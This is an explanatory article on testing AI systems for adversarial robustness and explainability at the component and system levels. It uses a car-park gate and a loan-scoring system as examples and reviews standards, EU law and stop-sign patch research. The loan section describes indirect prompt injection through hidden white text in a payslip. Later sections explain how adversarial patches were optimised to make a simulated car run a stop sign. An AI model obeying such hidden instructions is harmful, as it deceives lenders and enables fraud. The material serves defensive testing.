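# Testing complete AI systems for adversarial robustness and explainability

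## The system, the two properties and the levels of testing

An AI system is software, often with hardware attached, in which at least one part uses artificial intelligence. That part is usually a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Two of the many properties testers check are adversarial robustness and explainability. A system is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. It is explainable if people can learn from it, truthfully and in terms they can follow, why it produced a given result. The people a decision affects, and those who try to subvert it, deal with the whole system, which can fail even if its model passes its own tests. The main testing guides, however, mostly treat both properties as properties of the model.

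### Model, component and system

A staff car park with an automatic gate can serve as an example. A camera photographs each arriving car, and a program cuts the number plate out of the picture. The model, a neural network, converts the plate into letters and digits. A rule looks up the result in the permit list, the barrier goes up or stays down, and a screen shows a refused driver the reason. An attendant in a booth can overrule the machine.

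The *AI model* is the neural network alone. A *component* is any part that a tester can test by itself, such as the model, the cropping program or the lookup rule. The *AI system* is everything from the camera to the barrier, including the attendant and the attendant's instructions. Published definitions are vaguer about people. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the examination syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), defines an AI-based system as any system with one or more AI components, which leaves open whether the attendant belongs to it. This matters to a tester because the attendant may be the last check before a successful trick opens the barrier.

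Suppose a driver without a permit sticks black tape on the plate so that the network reads a 3 as an 8. In a *component-level test*, the tester gives the altered picture to the network and checks the characters it outputs. In a *system-level test*, the tester drives the car up to the camera and checks whether the barrier rises. Either test can reveal a failure that the other misses. The network may misread the taped plate, but the barrier stays down because no permit lists the misread number. Alternatively, the driver may hang a copy of a colleague's plate above the real one. The cropping program then picks the copy, the network reads it correctly, and the barrier rises.

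### Robustness

Letting permit holders in is a *functional* property of the gate because it concerns what the system does. *Non-functional* properties concern how well it does that task, such as how fast it works, how reliable it is in rain, and how easily a driver it turns away can understand why.

Robustness is hard to classify as either functional or non-functional. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), published jointly by two international standards organisations, sets out a quality model for AI systems, which is a fixed list of characteristics against which buyers and testers can check their requirements. It lists robustness under reliability and defines it as the degree to which a system "can maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", including unseen, biased, invalid and adversarial inputs and outside interference. This non-functional property is therefore measured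 by how much functional correctness the system loses. In their chapter on models, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues use both categories, classing adversarial vulnerabilities as functional risks and lack of AI robustness as a non-functional risk. The classification doesn't change the test itself, but it may matter in an organisation where one team runs the functional tests and another runs the rest, because each team can assume that attacks are the other's job.

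The definition's phrase "maintain its level" makes robustness relative to a baseline, so a tester has to measure ordinary performance first. A gate that misjudges one car in five both on an ordinary day and under attack counts as robust, even though it performs poorly. "Any circumstances" is more than a finite set of tests can cover, so somebody has to specify which circumstances count. Testing of any kind is also limited in what it can establish. In standard 24029-2 on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, from proving it, which requires formal analysis. The formal methods in that standard apply to the network, so a proof at the car park would cover the reading of the plate but not the cropping program, the lookup or the attendant.

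Adversarial robustness is the part of robustness that concerns inputs a person chooses in order to cause wrong or forbidden behaviour. It is easy to overlook when robustness is discussed as a whole. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give two example acceptance criteria for AI robustness, neither of which involves an attacker. One concerns a security alarm that temporarily loses its database connection, and the other concerns a device that overheats.

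### Explainability, and why the quality model lists transparency instead

The vocabulary for explanations is less settled. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary standard, describes explainability as a system's ability to convey the important factors behind its results in a form that people understand. The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) notes that the field's terms are inconsistent and defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

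The newer wording refers to a particular audience. The same explanation can work for the attendant and fail for the driver, so a test result means little unless the readers are specified. The wording also requires both that people understand the explanation and that it gives the actual reason for the result. An explanation can meet one condition without the other. If the screen shows "permit expired" and every driver understands it, but the barrier stayed down because the network misread the plate, the explanation is clear but false. *Fidelity* is the usual name for how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the result. Whether people can use the explanation has to be measured separately, with different methods.

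ISO/IEC 25059 includes transparency among its characteristics but mentions explainability only in a note, as one item in a list under "societal and ethical risk mitigation". In the standard, transparency means the degree to which appropriate information about the system, which can include its components, design choices and assumptions, reaches the people concerned. The example criteria from Dussa-Zieger and colleagues fit this meaning. One requires the system to return the version number of the deployed model and a link to its documentation.

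Transparency concerns the system in general, while explainability concerns why it made a particular decision. The car park's operator could publish the design of the network, the origin of its training pictures and the permit rule, and a driver at the closed barrier would still not know what went wrong. Conversely, a screen can give every driver the exact reason for the system's decision even if nobody outside the company knows who built the network.

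A new edition of the standard will probably not change this. According to the copy circulated by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST, 2026), national standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. The text had reached the final-draft stage by September 2026. The outline in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page in a public catalogue of software quality models, again puts robustness under reliability and transparency under interaction capability (the new name for usability), and does not list explainability. ISO's page for the draft includes explainability among the things the model accounts for, but no characteristic has that name. A test plan based only on the list of characteristics would therefore include no test of explanations.

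### The seven test levels

Software testers divide their work into *test levels*, each with its own object to test. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe seven levels for systems that use machine learning.

Two of the levels are specific to machine learning. *Input data testing* examines the data the model learns from and the data it receives in operation. For the gate, this includes checking whether the training pictures include dirty plates and plates at night. *Model testing* examines the trained model by itself.

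The other five come from conventional software testing. In the syllabus, *component testing* covers only the parts without AI, such as the user interface and the data pipeline, although the term ordinarily includes the model too. *Component integration testing* checks that the model receives the inputs it requires and that the other parts use its predictions correctly. *System testing* covers the assembled system and includes checking that the model still performs as well as it did when tested alone, which is a concern when developers have compressed a network to fit a small device. It also includes non-functional tests, for which the syllabus's example is measuring how long the whole system takes to deliver a prediction. *System integration testing* checks the connections with outside systems, such as a personnel database that supplies the permit list. *Acceptance testing* applies where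 the AI is a bought-in service, and checks whether that service is suitable for the intended system.

### What the division leaves to the system tester

Adversarial testing belongs to model testing in this scheme. As Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe it, the tester slightly alters legitimate inputs, often in ways no person would notice, to try to make the model misclassify them. A tester who can inspect the network's parameters uses them to work out effective alterations. A tester without that access can build a substitute model, craft inputs against it and try them on the original, assuming that the two models have similar boundaries between categories. In both cases, the model's prediction determines the result. In its technical report TR 29119-11 on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC (2020) had already defined adversarial testing by its purpose of finding defects in a machine-learning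 model.

In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues discuss it under generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), where it usually covers the complete system. They acknowledge that a red team can attack any AI-based system, though the core activity they describe is a long exchange of prompts meant to elicit harmful outputs. This suits a chatbot but has no obvious equivalent at a car-park gate.

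That leaves several jobs not clearly assigned to anyone. One is to take an alteration that fools the network, pass it through the camera, the cropping program and the lookup rule, and see whether the barrier rises. Another is to attack the parts without AI to see how the whole system responds. The syllabus comes close to this in its data pipeline tests, which look for openings to malware or poisoned data and deliberately feed in corrupted data, but these tests assess the integrity of the data. None of the seven levels includes a test of explanations. The syllabus mentions explainability as a difficulty with safety-related systems, and once as an example criterion, which requires a tool to map the relationships between a model's inputs and outputs with an average accuracy of at least 99.9%. This too is a criterion for the model. ISO/IEC TS 6254 does better by giving evaluation its own clause,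 though the clause is about evaluating "the explainability component".

A syllabus is an outline for an examination, and a tester who follows it can still run an adversarial test on the whole system. Still, the most recent international document has a similar arrangement. ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 42119-2 in November 2025, with requirements and guidance on applying the general software-testing standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, to AI systems. In its risk-based method, the tester identifies what could go wrong with the system and chooses test levels, test types and techniques to match. Its specialist test types cover data quality and AI models, and one clause covers reviewing systems built from expert knowledge. A separate part, TS 42119-7, covers red teaming.

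ISO/IEC wrote the 2020 technical report, TR 29119-11, mainly for testers new to AI, and as a technical report it describes the state of the art. The 2025 specification, TS 42119-2, covers much of the same material but also sets requirements. Its foreword does not list any document that it replaces, and the ISTQB syllabus lists both.

### Knowing what should have happened

At every level, the tester needs an expected result to compare with the actual one. Testers call the source of that expected result a *test oracle*. AI systems often have no reliable oracle, because outputs may vary from run to run, requirements are often vague, and some tasks have no single right answer. Without a reliable oracle, testers cannot tell whether a test has passed. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 presents this *test oracle problem* as the main challenge of the field.

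Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list several ways around the problem. Testers can agree on an acceptable range, ask experts, compare the system with another one, or use a second model to evaluate the output, though it may repeat the first one's errors. They can also use *metamorphic testing*, in which they change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a program that predicts age at death should give a lower figure when the number of cigarettes goes up, and testers can check this without knowing the correct age for anyone.

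The correct output is often easy to determine in a robustness test, because a small alteration to the input should not change it. A strip of tape on a number plate does not change whose car it is, so the gate should make the same decision as it would without the tape. This reasoning fails when the alteration is large. If the tape hides a character completely, no reading is correct, and whoever writes the requirement must decide whether the gate should refuse the car or call the attendant. The whole system is often easier to judge than its parts, because people can state a forbidden outcome, such as admitting a car without a permit, even where they cannot state every correct output. Systems built on language models lose some of this advantage, since much of their output is free text that someone has to judge, but a tester can still check whether the system made a payment or deleted a file.

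The tester has no oracle for explanations either, because checking one directly would require knowing the network's true reasons, and people want explanations precisely because they cannot see those reasons. Relations between inputs and outputs help here too. If the screen gives an expired permit as the reason, the tester can renew the permit in a test database and drive up again. If the barrier still stays down, the explanation was false or at least incomplete. If it rises, the explanation has passed this test but may fail another, since metamorphic tests do not catch every error and a badly chosen relation creates false confidence. Testing the whole system has one advantage over testing the model alone, which is that the lookup rule can record exactly what it compared, so the tester can read part of the true reason from that record.

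A test of whether people understand the explanation has no expected output. The tester has to watch members of the intended audience try to use the explanation, and has to decide beforehand how many of them must succeed.

The table compares the two kinds of test. Here, *attack success rate* means the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal. This rate depends heavily on whether the goal concerns one component or the whole system.

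| Test | Entry point | Thing judged | Measure | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, component | The component's own input, such as a cropped picture of a plate | That component's output | Attack success rate for a component goal, such as a misread plate | The developer or supplier, or an outsider with access to the component |
| Robustness, system | Where a real attacker would start, such as a plate in front of the camera | The final effect: does the barrier rise? | Attack success rate for a system goal, such as entry without a permit | Anyone with permission and a realistic copy of the whole system |
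| Explainability, component | The input to the model and its explanation tool | The explanation of the model's output | Fidelity to the model | Someone who can query the model many times; some methods also need its parameters |
| Explainability, system | A complete case, as a user would present it | The explanation that the audience receives | Fidelity to the whole path to the decision; share of the audience able to use the explanation | A tester who can alter cases and read the system's records, together with members of the audience |

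## Writing the requirement: attacker, audience and pass criterion

A requirement that a system "shall be robust and explainable" gives a tester nothing to measure. Whoever writes the requirement has to describe an attacker for robustness and a reader for explainability. Both properties also need a *pass criterion*, a measurable condition that the system must meet to pass. Somebody has to set it before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a threshold that the results already meet. The car-park gate has too few parts to show how much these choices matter, so from here on we use another invented example, a lender's system for consumer loans.

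### The loan system

A software company supplies the system and a lender uses it. An applicant fills in an online form and uploads payslips, bank statements and an employment contract. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write it) extracts figures from these documents, such as net monthly income and existing loan repayments, and writes a short summary. A scoring model, trained on the lender's past loans, rates how likely the applicant is to repay. Fixed policy rules, written as ordinary program code, can then refuse an application outright. One rule refuses anyone whose total loan repayments would exceed 40% of net income. A loan officer decides every application that the rules let through, with the extracted figures, the summary, the score and the original documents on screen. If an application is refused, another program writes to the applicant with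 the reasons.

For example, an applicant earns €2,400 a month after tax, already repays €750 a month on other loans, and asks for €15,000, which would add €310 a month. The rule allows total repayments of up to €960 a month. Hers would be €1,060, so her application fails.

Suppose she now adds white text to the white background of her payslip, telling the language model to report an income of €3,400. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a language-model system reads. If it works, the limit rises to €1,360 and her application passes the rule. Whether she gets the loan then depends on her score and on whether the officer opens the payslip, which still shows an income of €2,400.

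### The threat model

A *threat model* is a stated set of assumptions about what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness under the European Union's AI Act, separates "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that has to stay stable) from "robustness to what" (the changes it has to withstand). It treats an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague, because a model may handle varied inputs from its own field and fail completely on inputs from another. It also notes that attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may not be for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. A lender should expect attackers because it hands out money.

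In the loan example, the attacker's *goal* is to get approval for an application that the lender would refuse if it saw the true documents. Getting a false income into the system is only a step towards that. If the requirement counted misread incomes, a system would fail even if its officers caught every one. Other goals, such as stealing applicants' data or getting a rival's customers refused, need their own requirements.

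The attacker's *knowledge* is harder to settle. An outsider sees only the website, but a previous applicant has read a refusal letter, and a letter that explains the decision well will include the 40% rule. If anybody can download the language model, the attacker can also practise on a copy. It seems safer to assume the attacker has all of this and to withhold only the scoring model's parameters. The result will overestimate the risk from a casual cheat, but it won't depend on the 40% rule staying secret.

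The *entry point* is the public upload page, which excludes a bribed employee and anyone who tampers with the training data. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282), distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker gives the system instructions as part of the interaction, from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in data such as documents. The applicant's payslip has features of both, since she is the user and uploads it herself. A requirement that names the upload page covers her whichever label applies.

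*Permitted changes* are those that leave every fact a person can read on the documents unchanged. A payslip falsified to show €3,400 would deceive a human reader too, so it belongs in a fraud test. Because the readable facts stay the same, the expected result is the decision on the unaltered documents. The change can be any size, whereas CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". That definition would exclude a file with twenty pages of invisible text, which an attacker has no reason to avoid.

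The *budget* here is ten submissions per application, plus two weeks of practice on the attacker's own copy of the language model. An attacker is unlikely to spend more than €15,000 to obtain a single €15,000 loan. But a method that works can be reused for many loans or sold, so the value of one loan is only a rough guide to what attackers will spend.

### How many trials

Suppose the lender tolerates failure in at most 1% of cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the system would pass each trial with probability 0.99 and *n* independent trials with probability 0.99^*n*. The smallest *n* that brings this probability below 0.05 is 299, which gives 0.0495. A system that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass all 299 trials less than 5% of the time. Testers say that 299 trials without failure support 99% reliability at 95% confidence. The 95% is the minimum chance that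 the test rejects a system with a failure rate of 1% or more, not the probability that this particular system meets the requirement.

For any other tolerated failure rate *p*, the number of trials needed is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is roughly 3/*p*. A tolerance of 5% needs 59 trials, and 0.1% needs 2,995.

Allowing no failures keeps the test short, but it can reject good systems. A system with a 0.1% failure rate, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still fail the 299-trial test about 26% of the time. The lender could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same confidence and passes that system about 92% of the time. The lender must choose between the two tests before starting. A tester who runs 299 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 473 will pass a system with a 1% failure rate about 7.6% of the time, which exceeds the stated limit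 of 5%.

### An attacker who searches

All this assumes that the tester draws trials at random from the cases the claim covers, but an attacker does not choose at random. If one in every 10,000 ways of altering a payslip gets a false income past the whole system, a tester who tries 299 random alterations has about a 97% chance of finding none of them and reporting a clean result. An attacker with a copy of the language model can try tens of thousands of alterations overnight and submit only the most promising ones. This attacker may succeed close to 100% of the time, even though the failure rate over random alterations is still 0.01%.

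Repetition helps even an unskilled attacker. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10%. In a hundred attempts, it is about 63%. A system that only just meets a 99% requirement is therefore more likely than not to fail against an attacker who can try a hundred times. To reduce the chance of a success in a hundred attempts to 5%, the lender would need a failure rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and 5,841 trials without failure to support the claim. The lender could also limit how often one person may apply, but this changes neither model, so only a test of the whole system would measure its effect.

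A real attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than 63%. Sending the same document a hundred times is no better than sending it once if the system always treats it the same way. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later attempts than on the first.

One solution is to treat the attacker's whole campaign against an application as a single trial. The tester draws 299 applications at random from those that the policy rules refuse when given the true documents. An attack team spends its full budget of ten submissions on each application, and the trial fails if any submission is approved. Random sampling is used only to choose the applications, where it is justified, and the team searches for a successful attack within each trial. The team should develop its method on other applications and settle it before the test starts, so that the trials stay independent.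 The test may take up to 2,990 submissions, but the officers only have to judge those that get past the rules. The result applies only to this team and method, so a better team may still get through.

With these choices the robustness requirement reads:

> The attacker knows the policy rules, has a copy of the language model, and may submit each application up to ten times through the public upload page, altering it in any way that leaves every human-readable fact unchanged. Such an attacker obtains approval for fewer than 1% of the applications that the policy rules refuse on unaltered documents. The system passes if the attacker obtains no approvals in a random sample of 299 such applications. At least 98% of honest applications that satisfy the policy rules must also still reach a loan officer.

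Without the last sentence, a system that refuses everybody would meet the requirement. Which errors matter depends on the use, as Tamponi and colleagues show with two examples. A video filter for children can block some harmless films as long as it keeps the harmful ones out, and a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. A lender that turns away good customers loses business, so it has to limit both kinds of error.

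The requirement covers only refusals by the rules, because these have one right answer. Officers disagree about borderline cases, so an altered application might be approved only because a more generous officer reviewed it. To test refusals by officers, the tester has to submit altered and unaltered copies of the same applications and compare the approval rates.

### The explainability requirement

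In an explainability requirement, the counterpart of the attacker is the *audience*. The loan system has at least three audiences: the lender's staff who run it, the officer who weighs its score, and the applicant who gets the letter. This requirement concerns refused applicants who read their letter on their own and know nothing about credit scoring.

It also has to say which decision the letter explains. This should be the whole refusal, including how the system read the documents. For example, the language model might misread an applicant's income of €3,400 as €2,400 without anyone's interference. If she has the same repayments as the applicant above, the rule refuses her by mistake. A letter saying only that her repayments would exceed 40% of her income describes the rule correctly, but she can't use it to challenge the refusal. If the letter also says that the system took her income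 to be €2,400, she can see the error and object.

Finally, the requirement states what the reader must be able to do. A refused applicant can use the letter to dispute a wrong figure or to find out what would have to be different. The second use calls for a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change to the input would have changed the result. The applicant who really earns €2,400 would have passed the rule with an income of €2,650, or with existing repayments of €650.

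> When a policy rule refuses an application, the letter states the figures the system used and a change that would have avoided the refusal. The system passes if, for all 299 such letters drawn at random, making the stated change in a copy of the application removes the refusal, and if at least 80% of refused applicants, reading without help, can identify the figure to dispute if it is wrong and name the change.

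No attack team is needed for the figure of 299 here, because the letters come from ordinary applications, nobody is searching for a bad one, and a random sample represents them fairly. The 80% needs a separate calculation because it comes from a study with people. The wording "removes the refusal" is deliberately limited, because an applicant who gets past the rule still has to satisfy the officer, and a letter that promised her the loan would be false.

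### Two sample criteria from the syllabus

Two of the example acceptance criteria from Dussa-Zieger and colleagues cover subjects close to those of these requirements. They are teaching examples, and the syllabus says that criteria for AI systems often have to be statistical, but readers may still copy the examples.

One criterion in the syllabus requires a chatbot to score at least 95% in an internal red-teaming assessment, showing that it refuses to produce content that promotes violence, self-harm or hate speech. The syllabus lists this under societal and ethical risk, so a team looking up robustness would not find it. The criterion doesn't define what the 95% is a share of, which could be single prompts or whole conversations, and anyone can raise the score by adding easy ones. It also doesn't set a sample size. With 20 prompts, a chatbot passes by refusing 19, and one that refuses only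 78% of the time would pass about one assessment in twenty. Even if the 95% is accurate, a user who makes independent attempts with a 5% chance each is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. The criterion also doesn't require the chatbot to answer harmless requests, so one that refuses everything would score 100%.

The other is the 99.9% accuracy criterion for an explainability tool, which the syllabus lists under safety and applies to a nuclear power plant's control system. The 99.9% is an average, and the tool must cover 100% of the relationships between inputs and outputs. If the inputs are continuous quantities such as temperature and pressure, they have infinitely many possible combinations, and no test can cover them all. The average is a worse problem, because a plant that spends 0.1% of its time in abnormal states spends about nine hours a year in them, and a tool that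 was wrong during all nine could still average 99.9% over the year. It is also unclear what the tool must be accurate about. If it only has to predict outputs, an exact copy of the model would be fully accurate without explaining anything. The criterion also does not require operators to understand the tool, so one that no one in the control room understands could meet it.

### Legal duties in the European Union

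The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Four of its articles concern the two properties.

| Article | Who benefits | What the article requires | In the loan system |
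|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | Operation transparent enough for the deployer to interpret outputs and use them properly; instructions that include the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The lender can tell what a score means and how well the system withstood attack |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Means to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it | The officer can recognise a doubtful score and decide against it |
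| 15 | Anyone the system could harm | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | The system resists altered payslips |
| 86 | The person affected by an adverse decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision | The lender, on request, explains the refusal to the applicant |

Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness but puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. That paragraph also covers manipulated training data, tampered pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A provider therefore needs more than the single robustness requirement above, and whoever is responsible for "robustness" in the legal sense may not be considering attackers.

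The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it mainly postponed deadlines and left the core requirements unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on their definition of a high-risk system.

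Applicants already have a separate right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court,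 which then weighs the competing interests.

The word "actually" matters to a tester because it makes fidelity a legal matter. A letter that is easy to read but gives the wrong reason would fall short. The passage about different data describes something very like a counterfactual explanation, though the court didn't require that form.

This right applies to fully automated decisions, which include refusals by the policy rules. An officer's refusal may also count, because in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023) the court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose officers nearly always follow the score should assume that the right applies to all its refusals.

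### The draft standards

None of these provisions sets a numerical requirement. Tamponi and colleagues observe that Article 15 sets general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that, according to the Act itself, benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking. Technical standards are meant to fill this gap. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the duties that standard covers.

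The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and a European Parliament briefing counts the delay among the reasons for postponing the law, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis reports in *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work, aiming for the end of 2026. If national members respond favourably to a draft in the public enquiry, it skips the usual formal vote, and the comments go into the next version. The Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers only quality management under Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so it does not specify how well a system has to withstand attack.

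In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, described prEN 18229-2 as the part on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since divided the subject into separate parts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview dated July, lists part 1 as logging, part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight. DIN now lists accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5, both begun on 4 August 2026. The robustness part therefore started under its present number less than sixteen months before the duty applies to lenders, though the drafters can presumably reuse earlier work. No part has explainability in its title. DIN still offers the new part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary covers only transparency, so buyers could mistake it for the robustness part.

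For attacks, the more relevant draft is prEN 18282, which supports Article 15(5). Its enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and a catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. According to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. It has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, so providers will at least have to think about a threat model. They seem unlikely to find their threshold there, because the clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two others and the start of the next chapter, which leaves little room for figures suited to different kinds of system. CEN and CENELEC also allow a provider to substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies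 this in the technical documentation.

### Choosing the threshold

For now, the provider chooses the acceptable failure rate. This makes sense because the same rate may be trivial in one system and disastrous in another, and a single figure that suits both a lender and a hospital would be hard to find. But the provider also pays for the tests and wants to sell the product. Tamponi and colleagues warn of arbitrary choices and an excessive burden of interpretation. They propose general standards for shared principles, field-specific standards, and a common collection of methods and benchmarks that providers can add to. A standard for credit scoring could at least specify the threat model, so that lenders' results would be comparable.

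Until one exists, a provider can derive its threshold from the expected harm, so that others can challenge the choice. Suppose the policy rules refuse 20,000 applications a year and the lender expects one refused applicant in a hundred to attempt an attack. With 200 attackers, a success rate of 1% would mean two wrongly approved loans, or €30,000 of lending, which the lender may find acceptable. If one applicant in five tried, the same 1% would mean 40 loans and €600,000. The threshold depends mostly on an estimate of how many people will attack, which cannot be obtained by testing the system. The requirement should therefore state this estimate next to the 1%, so that the lender can check it against its fraud records.

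## What an attack on one component says about the whole system

Suppose the loan system's vendor reports that hidden instructions made its language model misread 40% of the payslips in a test. The lender's requirement is based on the number of wrongful approvals, which the lender can't work out from the 40% alone. The evidence for this comes mostly from research on self-driving cars, where a few teams have measured the same attacks against both a single component and the whole car.

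### Stop signs that a detector misses and a car obeys

A self-driving car's *object detector* is a neural network that finds and labels objects in each camera picture. Researchers have designed patches that can be printed and stuck on a stop sign to prevent a detector from recognising it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether such patches make a car run the sign. They paired three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) with four detectors. They printed the attacked signs at full size and filmed them with a phone on a real road, in nine stretches from 45 m away down to 4 m. They then ran the films through the detectors and measured the share of frames in each stretch in which the detector found the sign.

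The team then used a driving simulator, which holds the true position of every sign. They started from correct detections and deleted them at random, at the same rate as the real detector had missed the sign at that distance. The remaining detections went to the rest of the driving software, which included a tracker, a planner, and controllers for steering and speed. The simulated car approached each attacked sign ten times at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). Although the attacks had succeeded against the detectors in up to 71.2% of cases, the car never crossed the stop line.

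The 71.2% is itself misleading because it is the plain average of the miss rates in the nine stretches, and that detector, YOLO v2, doesn't recognise even a clean sign from more than 20 m away. The table averages the miss rates for clean signs the same way.

| Detector | Attack | Average miss rate, clean sign | Average miss rate, attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% |
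| YOLO v3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% |

The highest score in the last column therefore belongs to a patch that added less than five percentage points.

By the calculation used for the loan requirement, ten runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The zero-violation result also covers only combinations in which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, so the later experiments leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph.

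### Why the car still stopped

A detector processes each frame separately, and the *tracker* behind it combines the detections across frames. The tracker creates a track for an object after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row. As long as the track exists, the planner treats the sign as present. To make the car run the sign, an attacker has to ensure that no track exists when the car reaches the last point from which it can stop in time, about 15 m from the line at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker always had a track for the sign by then, because the patches worked poorly at the distances just before that point.

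The effect is easy to calculate for one of their attacks. The tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, needs three detections in a row to create a track. Under the FTE attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 87.3% of frames between 20 and 15 m. A car at 30 mph covers those five metres in 0.37 seconds, during which a camera taking 20 pictures a second records about seven frames. Let *p* be the detection rate, *q* = 1 − *p* the miss rate, and *a*(*n*) the chance that *n* frames go by without three detections in a row. If the frames are independent, then

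> *a*(*n*) = *q* · *a*(*n* − 1) + *pq* · *a*(*n* − 2) + *p*²*q* · *a*(*n* − 3), with *a*(0) = *a*(1) = *a*(2) = 1.

The three terms cover a first miss in the first, second or third frame, after which the count starts again. For *p* = 0.873 this gives *a*(7) = 0.053, so the tracker misses the sign in about 5% of approaches. Including the seven frames between 25 and 20 m, where the detection rate was 42.9%, lowers this to about 3%. At 3% per approach, the probability of ten runs without a violation is about 73%. Once the track exists, Autoware deletes it only after five misses in a row, and any given five frames have about a one in 30,000 chance of all being misses.

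The tracker's failure rate is far from proportional to the detector's miss rate. If the detector misses 12.7% of the frames, the tracker misses the sign about 5% of the time over those seven frames. At a miss rate of 50% the tracker fails 63% of the time, and at 94% it fails 99.9% of the time. A tester who knows only an average over all distances can't tell which of these applies.

*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a contest in which teams designed patches for the side of a truck so that a simulated car would drive into it. A few patches caused crashes, but one that fooled the detector more than 60% of the time did not, because it didn't suppress detections for long enough to defeat the tracker.

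### An attack designed around the braking distance

The failed attacks targeted only the detector. Wang and colleagues redesigned them for the whole car and called the method SysAdv. It makes two changes to how an attacker optimises a patch.

One change is to weight each sign size by how often it appears as the car approaches. Earlier attackers optimised their patches over all sizes equally, but a car approaching at constant speed spends most of its frames far away, where the sign is small. The sign's width *s* in pixels is inversely proportional to the distance, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². A sign 30 pixels wide should therefore count 16 times as much as one 120 pixels wide. The other change is to optimise only for distances that affect the outcome, from the point where the detector begins to recognise a clean sign down to the braking distance.

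With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. With either change alone, it was 20% to 28%. For FTE against YOLO v3, the detection rate between 20 and 15 m fell from 87.3% to 6.0%, and at 30 mph the car ran the stop sign in all ten runs, as predicted by the calculation above. The averages over all distances were poor predictors of violations. Against YOLO v2 at 25 mph, the original RP2 patch scored 71.2% and caused no violations, while a version with only the size correction scored 74.2% and caused violations in nine of ten runs.

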